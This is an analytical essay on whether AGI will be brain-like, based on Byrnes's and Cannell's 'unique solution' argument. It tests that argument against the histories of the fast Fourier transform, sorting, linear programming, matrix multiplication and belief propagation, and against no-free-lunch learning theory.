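# Brain-like AGI and the idea of a single best learning algorithm

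## What the claim says and how the argument runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can figure things out and get things done across domains, as adult humans and groups of humans can. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and an AI safety research fellow at the non-profit science institute Astera, thinks AGI will probably run on learning algorithms much like the brain's. So does Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI. They think that there is only one practical way to build AGI, that evolution found it first, and that engineers will find it too, whether they copy the brain or work it out independently. Their opponents think that many designs would work and that the brain's is one of them. If Byrnes and Cannell are right, much of what neuroscientists learn about the brain will also apply to future AGI.

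"General" here means able to work out how to do things without a built-in capacity for them, not able to solve every problem, which no algorithm or person can do. Byrnes's example is the moon landing. Humans did not evolve a capacity for going to the moon in the way that birds evolved one for building nests, yet they worked out how to go. In January 2026 he added a test case to his account of AGI: founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human stepping in at any point. By that standard, he does not count today's large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind the leading AI products, as AGI. Other people use looser definitions, so two forecasters can disagree about whether AGI has arrived while agreeing about what the machines can do.

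A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into a working model. To train a language model, engineers use an algorithm that takes a stretch of text, has the network predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The result is the trained model, with its knowledge, its skills and whatever goals it has picked up. The architecture is the fixed layout within which these adjustments happen. A transformer, the layout behind today's LLMs, takes in a long run of text at once, while a recurrent network carries a running memory from each step to the next. Byrnes draws a loose parallel with biology, in which the genome corresponds to the programmers' code, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's knowledge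 and habits to the trained model.

### What counts as brain-like

Byrnes attributes people's general intelligence to certain ingredients in the brain and its surroundings. He calls an AGI brain-like if its code uses similar algorithmic ingredients and can therefore do the same intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. It does not matter to him whether researchers reverse-engineered those ingredients or reinvented them without considering biology. Only the algorithms have to be similar, so the code need not imitate spiking neurons, and simulating a particular person's brain is a different project. He also does not expect engineers to reproduce every part of the brain. Some people born without a sense of smell, or without a cerebellum, or paralysed from birth, have normal or high intelligence, which suggests that a designer could leave a good deal out.

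A designer of brain-like AGI could leave out human motives, among other things. If the brain learns partly by reward, something has to specify what it finds rewarding, such as sweet food or the absence of pain. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell found that guess reasonable. Byrnes expects companies building brain-like AGI to write quite different reward functions, and expects the resulting systems to have motives unlike those of any person or animal.

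The category has no sharp boundary. When a reader asked Byrnes where he drew the line, he said the biggest consideration was probably whether an algorithm is "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. A model-based learner also builds a model of its world and plans with it, and in an actor-critic design one component chooses actions while another estimates how well things are likely to turn out. Byrnes added that this family includes something like a thousand different models. An earlier version of his text also listed ingredients that popular machine-learning methods mostly lacked, such as thoughts that combine an immediate action, a long-range prediction and a flexible plan. A reader suggested that an LLM-driven agent, planning by writing out its reasoning, might already qualify. Byrnes deleted the passage and replied that he still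 believed something like it, but that it would take some work to pin down.

That short exchange matters because the claim's meaning depends on what counts as "brain-like." If the term means only that a system learns from experience and spreads each concept over many adjustable connections, every leading AI system already qualifies, and the forecast is true but not very informative. If it means the full set of ingredients, including the ones Byrnes found hard to specify, the forecast is bold and could turn out false.

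For planning purposes, Byrnes sorts possible AGI into brain-like, "prosaic" (built like today's most impressive deep neural networks) and other. He does not expect these categories to hold up fully as AGI develops. He compares them to the guesses someone in 1870 might have made about human flight, that it would be like birds, like airships or like neither. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds closely but left out the flapping, used propellers of a kind already found on airships, and added much of their own.

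### One solution or a giant universe

In the same 2022 post, Byrnes named two opposite views of what AGI algorithms could be like. On the Unique Solution view, the abilities people expect of AGI (learning, understanding, planning, reasoning, inventing) pose a problem that may have just one natural practical solution. If so, AGI algorithms would resemble those of human brains, which already solve it. He cites Cannell for this view. On the Giant Universe view, the range of possible AGI algorithms is vast, and every human mind that has ever existed falls within one tiny part of it.

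For the Giant Universe view, he cites *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay maps possible minds as nested regions. Humans are a dot within a region of enhanced but still recognisable people, which lies within a region of everything such people might grow into, which lies within the space of minds in general. Yudkowsky supports this picture with a count. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion descriptions of minds that fit into a trillion bits or fewer, so the claim "all minds do X" has that many chances to be false, and "some mind does X" has that many chances to be true. He was arguing against the habit of talking about "AIs" as if they formed a natural class like humans.

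The count is sound, but it covers only descriptions of minds. It doesn't show which of those minds anyone could build, or how many of them could learn physics on an affordable computer. Yudkowsky had opened with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that animals, plants and bacteria share, and had remarked that two AI designs might differ more than a human does from a petunia. Phil Goetz, a commenter at the time, agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected the illustration, because ATP synthase is a building block and things made from the same blocks can still differ enormously. His objection is also relevant to the Unique Solution view, since two systems might share every algorithmic ingredient and still be very different minds.

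Byrnes thinks that people on the two sides often misunderstand each other because they confuse the learning algorithm with the trained model. He is close to the Unique Solution view about learning algorithms and to the Giant Universe view about the trained models they produce. He argues that one brain-like learning algorithm, given a thousand different reward functions, can produce a thousand trained models with wildly different desires, though they might all behave alike for a while because money, knowledge and influence are useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky's map shows minds, including what they know and want, so much of what it shows is compatible with a single learning algorithm.

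The other distinction is between possible and practical algorithms. Even if only one practical learning algorithm scales up to AGI, many impractical ones would reach it given unlimited resources. Byrnes's examples are a program that re-enacts the evolution of animals and AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a generally intelligent agent. AIXItl works through all programs up to a chosen length, and each extra bit of length doubles their number. The Giant Universe claim is about possible algorithms, while the Unique Solution claim is only about practical ones, so both can be true.

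A decade earlier, a reader called stcredzero had made a similar distinction in a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), a repost of Yudkowsky's essay for discussion. stcredzero contrasted the practically boundless range of possible AIs with the narrower set that human civilisation could discover in the near term, which is the set a forecaster needs.

The remaining dispute is over how many learning algorithms could reach AGI at a price somebody would pay. The answer depends on the price, because a method that is hopeless on one budget may be merely wasteful on a budget a thousand times larger. The set of practical algorithms therefore grows as computing gets cheaper, and an algorithm that is the only practical one now may have alternatives a decade later.

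### The argument in five premises

Neither Byrnes nor Cannell sets the case out as a list, but the inference from "one natural solution" to "AGI will be brain-like" needs roughly these steps:

1. General intelligence is one problem, with a common solution, and not a collection of separate ones.
2. That problem has few practical solutions, perhaps only one.
3. The brain runs one of them.
4. Engineers can find it.
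5. They will find it before some other design reaches AGI.

If all five steps hold, the first AGI will be brain-like. The chance that all five hold is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later one given those before it. A person who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 59%. The conclusion is at least that likely, because brain-like AGI could also come first if many designs would work, since the brain was the only working example engineers had to study.

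Premise 1 is a claim about what intelligence is. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, describes such a machine as a general-purpose computer extended and amplified by a universal learning algorithm, and treats the brain as one specific type. Yudkowsky (2002), in a book chapter, instead described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised, interdependent processes on five levels, from code and the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. If he was right, engineers might find a different substitute at each level. Three workable options on each of five levels would give 243 combinations, or fewer if the parts have to fit one another closely, and premise 2 would also be in doubt. Learning theory bears on premise 1 because it sets limits on what any single learner can do across all problems. Neuroscience does too, since some researchers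 see one general learner in the brain and others see a set of evolved, specialised systems.

Evidence for premise 2 has to come from cases in which people or evolution searched for a solution more than once. For example, several people discovered the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into its frequencies, more or less independently. In AI research, engineers have devised methods and later learned that the brain seems to use them. These cases support the premise only if the engineers had not taken the idea from neuroscience, and Byrnes concedes that deep learning did take its basic elements from there. Controlled comparisons of architectures can also test the premise. If very different architectures learn equally well from the same data and computing power, then practical solutions are not so scarce.

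The brain supports premise 3 but not premise 2. Premise 3 says that the brain's algorithm is one of the practical learning algorithms that reach AGI. Premise 2 says that there are few such algorithms, or that they closely resemble one another. Human intelligence shows only that at least one exists, which would be just as true if there were a million. Similarly, a soaring bird proved that a heavy body can stay up in the air, but it didn't settle whether wings have to flap or rule out wingless craft such as airships.

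In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) supports premise 2 by arguing that evolution found the same general learning architecture several times, in both vertebrates and invertebrates. Repeated discovery would suggest that there are few solutions. But those lineages all evolved with neurons and under similar limits on energy and size, so their similarity is weaker evidence about what an engineer with silicon chips would find.

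Premise 3 also requires the brain to have a learning algorithm that can be described separately from everything the brain has learned, which is a stronger claim than that people are intelligent. Part of the case for it is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that the neocortex repeats roughly one circuit design throughout. Whether that hypothesis is true is a question for neuroscience.

On premise 4, Byrnes and Cannell agreed in 2022 that existing chips could probably run an AGI at a reasonable price, so only the algorithms were missing. They disagreed about how hard those would be to find. Cannell thinks ideas are much easier to come by than hardware, so once many groups can afford enough computing, somebody will supply the missing ideas. Byrnes doubts this, citing belief propagation, a method for updating many linked probabilities together, which Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes did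 not think a shortage of computers explained why nobody had published it in 1962 or even 1922. He would not be surprised if AGI arrived ten or twenty years after sufficient hardware. The relevant evidence is the history of how ideas in AI came about and the current state of knowledge about the brain.

Premise 5 concerns which approach will reach AGI first, and its strength depends on premise 2. If there is strictly one practical solution, no other design can get there first, and premise 5 adds little. If there are a few, an improved LLM could easily be first, even if the brain's method is better. Measurements of efficiency and the record of what each kind of system has achieved so far are relevant here. The criteria for calling a system brain-like also matter, because Byrnes predicts that researchers on other paths will probably fail "and/or gradually pivot / converge towards brain-like approaches".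 If a company reached AGI by adding memory, planning and learning from reward to an LLM, Byrnes could count that as convergence on the brain, while a critic could count it as success for a rival design. The result would settle the argument only if both had said beforehand which ingredients matter.

### Where Byrnes and Cannell stand

Byrnes thinks the probability is well above 50% that people will eventually build an AGI brain-like enough for his work on its safety to be very relevant, though he adds "who knows, really". This claim is weaker than premise 5, because it would still hold if an LLM reached AGI first and a brain-like system followed. In his 2022 post, he made the bolder claim that researchers on broadly brain-like paths will probably succeed and that everyone else will probably fail or switch to such a path.

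Byrnes does not want researchers to succeed in building brain-like AGI under present conditions. He thinks it will probably kill everyone, and he studies it as a threat. In a passage added in June 2026, he compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, rather than to a rocket-safety engineer who loves rockets. It is therefore hard to attribute his forecast to enthusiasm for the technology, although his choice of career does depend on the forecast being at least plausible.

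Cannell holds the Unique Solution view with more confidence and extends it further. He calls reverse engineering of the brain the "natural convergent path" to AGI and sees deep learning as that same project, partly deliberate and partly accidental. His examples are the simple on-off response of artificial neurons, the routine rescaling of signals inside a network, and the attention mechanism of transformers, which he likens to fast-changing synapses. He expects trained models to converge too. He argues that intelligent systems end up with largely similar aims, and that their architectures matter less than the data they learn from, which will be human culture. He therefore expects AGI to be familiar and "anthropomorphic". Byrnes disagrees, because he thinks the same learning algorithm with a different reward function can produce something thoroughly alien.

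Cannell thought deep learning was close to the brain, but he found it unlikely that the transformers of 2022 would scale to AGI, because they give up recurrence. He believed great creative work depends on long chains of thought in which each step feeds the next. Letting a model write notes to itself would probably help, he thought, but only within tight limits. He still put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%. Byrnes allowed 5 to 30 years for finding the missing algorithms and another 5 to 10 for refinement and training, which from 2022 gives about 2032 to 2062. He described this estimate as not much better than a wild guess.

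Their reasons differ as well. Cannell holds that brains are Pareto-efficient computers, meaning that no design could improve on them in one respect without doing worse in another, and that progress in hardware is therefore progress towards the brain. Byrnes took no position on whether brains are that efficient, but asked why a wildly different algorithm could not approach the same limits. The question is a good one, because a limit fixes only how well a design can perform. Several designs may reach it by different means, so premise 2 would still be open even if brains were Pareto-efficient.

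Byrnes's own grounds are harder to examine because he withholds some of them. He usually explains his work by saying only that brain-like AGI is plausible and that somebody should plan for it. In the 2022 post he called this a "polite diplomatic cop-out" for a much stronger belief, which he declined to defend for "infohazard" reasons. A persuasive account of why the brain's method will win might help people build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. He also holds back on how far deep learning already resembles the brain, a question he thinks matters slightly for safety and a great deal for building AGI. However, Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), a podcast episode, spends about eleven minutes on why brain-like AI might be the most likely path.

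Readers can check the arguments Byrnes has published, but not the confidence he bases partly on reasons he has withheld. A well-informed specialist's confidence deserves some weight. But he would publish much the same thing whether the withheld reasons were strong or weak, so they cannot make up for gaps in the published case, which is modest. On the central question of whether the learning problem has one natural solution, Byrnes claims in print only that the idea is "at least plausible" and that the success of brain-like methods in AI is some evidence for it. A reader who reaches a lower probability than his from the public evidence has not necessarily made a mistake.

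## What the fast Fourier transform and other algorithms show

Byrnes's main example of a problem with a natural solution is the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which several people invented more or less independently. Its history is well documented, and its mathematics is exact enough to check how far the solution is unique.

### The transform and the fast way to compute it

The discrete Fourier transform takes a list of N numbers and finds the strength of each frequency in it. In IBM Research's example, the numbers are the heights of a sound wave at regular intervals, and the transform turns them into N new numbers, one for each frequency. Engineers use it throughout signal processing. MIT News (2012) says people also use it to compress images and audio, solve differential equations and price stock options.

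Call the samples x(0) to x(N − 1) and the outputs X(0) to X(N − 1). The definition is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · wⁿᵏ, summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

where w is the complex number e^(−2πi/N). Multiplying by w means turning through one Nth of a full circle, so the powers of w repeat after N steps. Each of the N outputs takes N multiplications, which makes N² in all.

The fast method starts by separating the samples in even positions from those in odd positions:

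X(k) = Σ x(2m) · w²ᵐᵏ + wᵏ · Σ x(2m + 1) · w²ᵐᵏ, summed over m = 0, 1, …, N/2 − 1.

Since w² turns through one part in N/2 of a circle, each sum is itself a Fourier transform of a list half as long. Call the two half-length transforms E(k) and O(k). They repeat after N/2 steps, and going half-way round the circle multiplies a number by −1, so for k below N/2

X(k) = E(k) + wᵏ · O(k)
X(k + N/2) = E(k) − wᵏ · O(k).

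One multiplication now contributes to two outputs. The half-length transforms can be split the same way, and so on, until only single numbers remain.

Take the four samples 3, 5, 3, 1, for which w = −i. The even-position samples are 3 and 3, with the two-point transform E(0) = 3 + 3 = 6 and E(1) = 3 − 3 = 0. The odd-position samples are 5 and 1, so O(0) = 6 and O(1) = 4. Combining them gives

X(0) = 6 + 6 = 12
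X(1) = 0 + (−i)(4) = −4i
X(2) = 6 − 6 = 0
X(3) = 0 − (−i)(4) = 4i.

Dividing X(0) by 4 gives the average of the samples, which is 3. X(1) and its mirror image X(3) describe a sine wave of height 2 that completes one cycle in four samples. The original list is 3 plus that wave: 3 + 0, 3 + 2, 3 + 0, 3 − 2.

With four samples the saving hardly matters. With 1,024, the direct method needs 1,024² = 1,048,576 complex multiplications. The "radix-2" method just described needs 512 in each of its ten rounds of halving, or 5,120 in all, about 205 times fewer. (IEEE's *Fft* puts the saving at roughly a hundredfold, which matches the ratio of N² to N log₂ N.) The fast method is also more accurate, because rounding errors build up over fewer operations.

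### How many people found it

Burrus (1997), in *Notes on the FFT*, attributes the earliest known description of the fast Fourier transform to Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1805. According to *The FFT* (2000), Gauss wanted to interpolate the orbits of asteroids from equally spaced observations, and he had good reason to look for a shortcut because he faced a huge calculation by hand. His account was published in 1866, after his death, in a Latin that few later engineers could read.

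James Cooley of IBM, whose name is on the modern version, told much of the later history in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (1987). In 1942 Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published the doubling method for people working with desk calculators. They reported that it took 10 minutes for 8 coefficients, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. Eight times as many coefficients therefore took 14 times as long, close to the factor of 16 that N log N predicts. If the time had grown as N², 64 coefficients would have taken 640 minutes. Yet Danielson and Lanczos remarked only that the halving could be applied "twice or three times", and valued it as much for catching arithmetical errors as for saving labour.

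In 1948 L. H. Thomas needed to compute a large Fourier transform on punched-card machines, so he generalised a method from a handbook by Karl Stumpff. I. J. Good published a full account of a very similar idea in 1958. Around 1963 John Tukey described his factorisation to the physicist Richard Garwin at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers. Garwin wanted to use it to detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records, and pressed Cooley to program it. Cooley and Tukey published the algorithm in 1965. At almost the same time, Lloyd Welch at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory derived an FFT algebraically without having seen any of the earlier work.

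Byrnes's "more-or-less" is fair, since not all of these count as separate discoveries. Thomas started from Stumpff's book. Tukey knew of Good's paper and sent Cooley to it when a patent attorney asked whether the idea was new. Cooley at first believed that Lanczos had taken the doubling idea from the mathematician Carl Runge, but later concluded that Lanczos had found it himself. A 1924 book by Runge and a co-author also contains the idea. That leaves Gauss, Lanczos and Welch as fairly clear cases, Tukey as a likely one and Runge as a possible one, and Cooley had heard of several more.

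The story also bears on his disagreement with Cannell over whether ideas are easy to come by once the hardware exists. In 1953 Cooley, then a programmer, worked with Tukey on a statistical method that was attractive because it avoided large Fourier transforms, which took too much computation. A faster way to compute them had been in print for eleven years, in a journal that few numerical analysts read. Cannell could reply that computers, and the new devices that fed them digitised signals, created the demand that finally made the idea widely known. Both points seem right. The idea was available long before electronic computers, but most of the people who needed it didn't hear of it until those computers had been in use for more than a decade.

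### One algorithm or a family

The algorithm those people found is one of a large family. By 1997, Burrus could cite a bibliography of more than 3,400 entries on efficient ways to compute the transform.

Some members of the family compute the same transform with fewer operations. *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms From Matrix Non-Rigidity* (Alman and Rao, 2022) lists the successive operation counts for lengths that are powers of two, including every addition and multiplication of real numbers. The Cooley-Tukey method uses about 5N log₂ N operations. The split-radix method of 1968, which breaks a transform into one half and two quarters, uses about 4N log₂ N. A modified split-radix method from 2004 lowered the 4 to 3.78, a theoretical refinement in 2017 to 3.77, and Alman and Rao's own method to 3.75. For 1,024 samples, ignoring smaller terms, going from 5 to 3.75 lowers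 the count from about 51,200 operations to 38,400, so nearly sixty years of work on the best-known version reduced it by a quarter.

Other FFT algorithms handle lengths that repeated halving cannot. Good and Thomas's prime-factor method, which Burrus calls the "other" FFT, applies when N is a product of numbers with no common divisor. It rearranges the samples into a grid, which removes the multiplications by powers of w between stages. Cooley explains that factors with no common divisor cannot all be small, which limits the savings because they come from small factors. The method is still used. *Multiplierless DFT Approximation Based on the Prime Factor Algorithm* (2026), for example, builds a 1,023-point transform from transforms of length 3, 11 and 31.

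A prime N can't be factored, but Charles Rader's method reorders the samples so that the transform becomes a convolution (a sliding weighted sum) of length N − 1, which other FFTs can compute quickly. Leo Bluestein's method works for any length. It uses the identity nk = (n² + k² − (k − n)²)/2 to replace the product nk in the exponent with terms that depend on n alone, on k alone, and on k − n. The term in k − n again makes the transform a convolution.

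The fastest variant depends on the length of the transform and on the machine. FFTW, a free library that Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson wrote at MIT, assembles each transform from small pre-written routines and can time several combinations on the user's computer before choosing one. Burrus considered it the fastest FFT available in 1997 for most lengths on most computers. He also mentions a method for short lists in which the number of operations still grows as N², since growth rates are a poor guide to speed in small cases. *Discrete Fourier Transform Speed in SPNG* (Viren, 2025) advises physicists at Brookhaven on choosing a "faster" array size, because speed depends on the prime factors of the length.

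The whole family of FFT algorithms can lose its advantage if the problem changes a little or efficiency is measured differently. Many signals contain only a few strong frequencies. In 2012 a group at MIT presented a sparse Fourier transform that saves work by not computing frequencies whose strength is close to zero. MIT News reported that it improves on the FFT in a large range of practical cases. *Sparse Integer Fourier Transform and Its Application In Machine Learning* (2026) scores transforms by the number of non-trivial multiplications times a figure for how wide a range of values the hardware must handle, where lower is better. An approximate transform built from small integers scores 80 in one configuration, against 1,024 for the exact FFT.

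So the FFT is a single algorithm only when described broadly. Nearly all the exact methods exploit the repetition among the powers of w, and most do so by breaking a large transform into smaller ones. But an engineer who needs a working program has to choose among a dozen methods. Byrnes could fairly answer that he needs only the broader kind of similarity, though that makes his forecast less specific.

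### What the lower bounds say

No one has proved that the FFT is a "unique solution" in the stronger sense that no algorithm could do better. Any method must at least read its N inputs, and *An n log n Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) explains that nobody then had a better lower bound without strong assumptions about how the algorithm works. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern showed that the unnormalised transform needs at least ½N log₂ N steps if the algorithm never multiplies by a number larger than 1 in magnitude. According to *Tighter Fourier Transform Complexity Tradeoffs* (2014), an algorithm that beats N log N by some factor must include a step that can magnify rounding errors in proportion to that factor.

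Most specialists nonetheless thought that the work could not grow more slowly than N log N. Alman and Rao called this a popular conjecture and cited the small number of improvements since 1965 as evidence. But on 25 September 2026 OpenAI released a preprint with a method whose work, in exact arithmetic, grows slightly more slowly than N log N. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, refined a later version of that method. Their algorithm handles any length N with work proportional to N(log N)^(1 − 0.0030201659), and they checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

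For a trillion samples, (log n)^0.00302 is about 1.01, so the new method saves only about one per cent before counting the constant factor. The construction combines a basic unit with itself 11,640 times, which affects that constant. Nobody will replace FFTW with this method, but it shows that the one Gauss, Lanczos and Welch each arrived at was not the best possible, even in terms of growth rate. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that OpenAI published another paper in November with a faster transform and a claimed limit on how fast any circuit for the transform could be.

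### Problems with several good methods

The FFT is also a favourable example for the idea of a single best algorithm. Sorting a list is an equally old and exactly defined problem, and it has a proved lower bound. A method that compares pairs of items must be able to distinguish every possible starting order, so for 1,000 items it needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort comes close to that number, but in its usual form it needs spare memory. Quicksort needs very little spare memory and is usually faster in practice, though an unlucky input can make its running time grow as N². For a dozen items, insertion sort, which puts each item into its place in turn, is faster than both. If the items are whole numbers of limited size, radix sort can sort them without comparisons, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Standard software libraries often combine two or three of these methods.

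Linear programming is a harder case for the Unique Solution view, because its main methods work on different principles. The problem is to maximize a quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labour and materials. The permitted choices form a many-sided solid, and a best choice, where one exists, can be found at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the result as it goes. Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar made practical in 1984, move through the inside of the solid. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built examples on which the simplex method visits every corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added dimension. Interior-point methods are guaranteed to avoid such exponential growth in the number of steps. Commercial solvers still include both methods,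 and some run them side by side and use whichever answer comes first. The simplex method is especially useful for re-solving a problem after a small change, since it can start from the previous solution.

The best matrix multiplication method in theory is now very different from the one people use in practice. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers the textbook way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating the trick on blocks of larger grids lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. For a 4-by-4 grid, applying the trick twice takes 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement for that case in 56 years.

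Much larger claims followed in 2026. According to Kasanmascheff, OpenAI showed in October that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 (2.25) for complex entries, though NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives the October figure as 2.371177. On 24 November OpenAI claimed that no exact method could go below 9/4, which conflicts with the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun's claim that the true value is 2. In December, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reported that the machine-checked proof covered only part of OpenAI's result and that independent confirmation was still pending.

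For grids with 4,096 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would cut the work by a factor of 512 if the constants in front were equal, but they are far from equal. In October, thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice. The software that trains today's neural networks mostly uses the textbook method, arranged to suit the chip's memory. Physical computers run faster when memory access is regular and the steps are simple and parallel, and counting multiplications doesn't capture this.

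### Belief propagation

Byrnes's second candidate is belief propagation. He thinks it is hard to say whether an extraterrestrial civilisation would invent it in a form humans could recognise, but finds it plausible.

Belief propagation updates linked probabilities without listing every combination. Suppose twenty yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends directly only on its neighbours, and somebody learns the last one and wants the updated probability of the first. Listing every combination means handling 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. In belief propagation, each variable instead passes its neighbour a message of two numbers, which summarise how well "yes" and "no" fit all the evidence on the sender's side. Each message takes about four multiplications, so the nineteen links need about 76. The method needs so few because ab + ac equals a(b + c), which means a sum that appears in many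 places needs computing only once. In 2000 Srinivas Aji and Robert McEliece showed that belief propagation and the FFT are both special cases of one general scheme built on that rule.

Robert Gallager's 1962 paper on error-correcting codes used essentially the same kind of message passing as belief propagation to recover a signal from a noisy channel. Judea Pearl published belief propagation in 1982, and Byrnes wondered why nobody had done so twenty years earlier. Researchers recognised the connection to Gallager's work only in the 1990s. Belief propagation is therefore a better example of a natural solution than Byrnes suggested, because people with different problems arrived at it separately. Byrnes also used it against Cannell as an example of an idea that came decades late for no good reason, but it is a weaker example of that because the delay was partly in noticing that two fields had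 the same idea.

However, it doesn't dominate on every network. It gives exact answers on a chain, or any other network without loops. Where the links form loops, messages can go round and count the same evidence twice, so the answers are approximate and the process sometimes never settles. People then turn to other methods, such as merging variables into clusters until the loops vanish, or drawing many random samples. The best of these depends on the network.

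### What lets one method dominate

Three conditions hold in the cases where one approach has come close to dominating. The task has an exact specification, so any two correct programs give the same output and differ only in efficiency. People agree on how to measure that efficiency. And every instance of the problem has the same structure to exploit. For example, a Fourier transform of 1,024 samples involves more than a million multiplications by powers of w, but only 1,024 different powers, whatever the samples are.

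If any one of these conditions is missing, other algorithms can compete. Sorting has an exact specification, but its users care about memory and worst cases as well as speed. Linear programs share a definition, but only some have a structure that suits moving along the edges of the feasible region. The usual Fourier transform methods are no longer the obvious choice if a user will accept an approximate answer or knows that most frequencies are absent. Matrix multiplication shows that an exact specification is not enough by itself to rule out competing algorithms.

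Learning does poorly on the first condition because a learner must generalise to cases it has not seen, and many different generalisations fit the data it has. Its preference among them is its inductive bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory imply that no bias is best across all conceivable problems. A designer can also aim to save data, computation, energy or time, and saving one often means using more of another. An animal that may not survive a second mistake would weigh these differently from a company with a warehouse full of chips.

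The third condition is the one the Unique Solution view has the best chance of meeting. The world has more structure than a random sample of conceivable problems would. Objects persist, causes mostly act nearby, and large things consist of smaller things that recur elsewhere. If all the problems that matter to a general intelligence share enough of this structure, one learning algorithm might exploit it as thoroughly as the FFT exploits the powers of w. Nobody has shown that these problems share enough structure, or that only one kind of algorithm could exploit it.

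Parts of the learning problem meet all three conditions. To train a neural network by gradual correction, a program must work out how the error would change if each adjustable number changed slightly. This problem has an exact answer, a clear measure of the arithmetic required, and a structure given by the chain rule of calculus. The standard method is backpropagation, which computes all those effects in one backward sweep and which several people discovered separately between the 1960s and the 1980s. A learning system could therefore contain several natural components and still have more than one good way to combine them.

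### What repeated discovery is evidence of

Repeated discovery shows that a solution is easy to reach, which may be enough to predict what engineers will build. A defender of Byrnes doesn't need to claim that the FFT is the only solution or the best one. Gauss found an FFT in 1805, even though faster transforms were mathematically possible.

This reply is a good one, and a simple probability calculation shows how much it establishes. If ten solutions are equally easy to reach, the chance that four independent searches all end at the same one is one in a thousand. If a hundred solutions exist but 90% of searches end at one particular solution, the chance is about 66%. If only one solution exists, the chance is 100%. Four independent discoveries of the same method are therefore strong evidence against ten equally accessible alternatives, but almost no evidence about whether less accessible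 ones exist.

Evolution is the only search that has produced human-level general intelligence, and a single search cannot show how many solutions exist. Byrnes's comparison with the FFT becomes more convincing only if AI researchers and evolution have independently arrived at the same ingredients, which is why he regards such cases as the stronger evidence.

How easily a search finds an algorithm also depends on where it starts. Gauss, Lanczos and Welch all started from the same formula and had much the same mathematics to work with. By contrast, evolution had to build its solution from living cells through small changes that each left a working animal, while engineers start with fast arithmetic, exact memory and the internet as a source of learning material. Even a small difference in approach can lead to a different algorithm. Thomas wanted to compute the same transform as Lanczos, but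 he started from the examples in Stumpff's handbook and arrived at the prime-factor method.

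## What learning theory says about a best learner

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no learning algorithm beats any other on average if every conceivable problem counts equally. People often cite this "no-free-lunch" theorem against the idea of a single best learner, but the result depends entirely on counting all problems equally.

### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has to work out an unknown rule that takes two bits and returns one. Each of the four possible inputs has two possible outputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The learner sees the correct output for three inputs and must guess the output for the fourth. If it sees that 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1 and 10 gives 1, only two of the 16 rules fit.

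| Input | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

Guessing 1 for the last input is right if the rule is OR and wrong if it is XOR, and the three observations fit both rules equally well. The same problem arises whatever outputs the learner sees, because the 16 rules form eight pairs that agree on the three observed inputs and differ on the fourth. Both rules in a pair give the learner the same data, so it makes the same guess for both and is right for exactly one of them. Every learner therefore guesses correctly for 8 of the 16 rules, including one that always guesses 0 and one that bets against every pattern it notices.

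More data does not help a learner predict inputs it hasn't seen. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, and after a learner has seen 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) still fit. Exactly half of those rules give 1 for any particular unseen input.

Wolpert's general theorem is that if every target function is equally likely and the measure of error meets certain conditions, all learners have the same expected error on cases outside the training data, whatever that data is. The restriction to unseen cases matters because a learner can do well on old ones by memorising them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates the result with two scientists who each test several learning methods on data they have held back. The first uses the most accurate method, a procedure called cross-validation, and the second uses the least accurate. Averaged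 over all possible functions, they do equally well on unseen cases.

### A world with patterns in it

The standard reply to the No Free Lunch theorem is that real-world problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an explainer by Byrnes, starts from the same assumption of complete ignorance, that every possible function is equally likely, but someone who has watched the sun rise for years is not completely ignorant.

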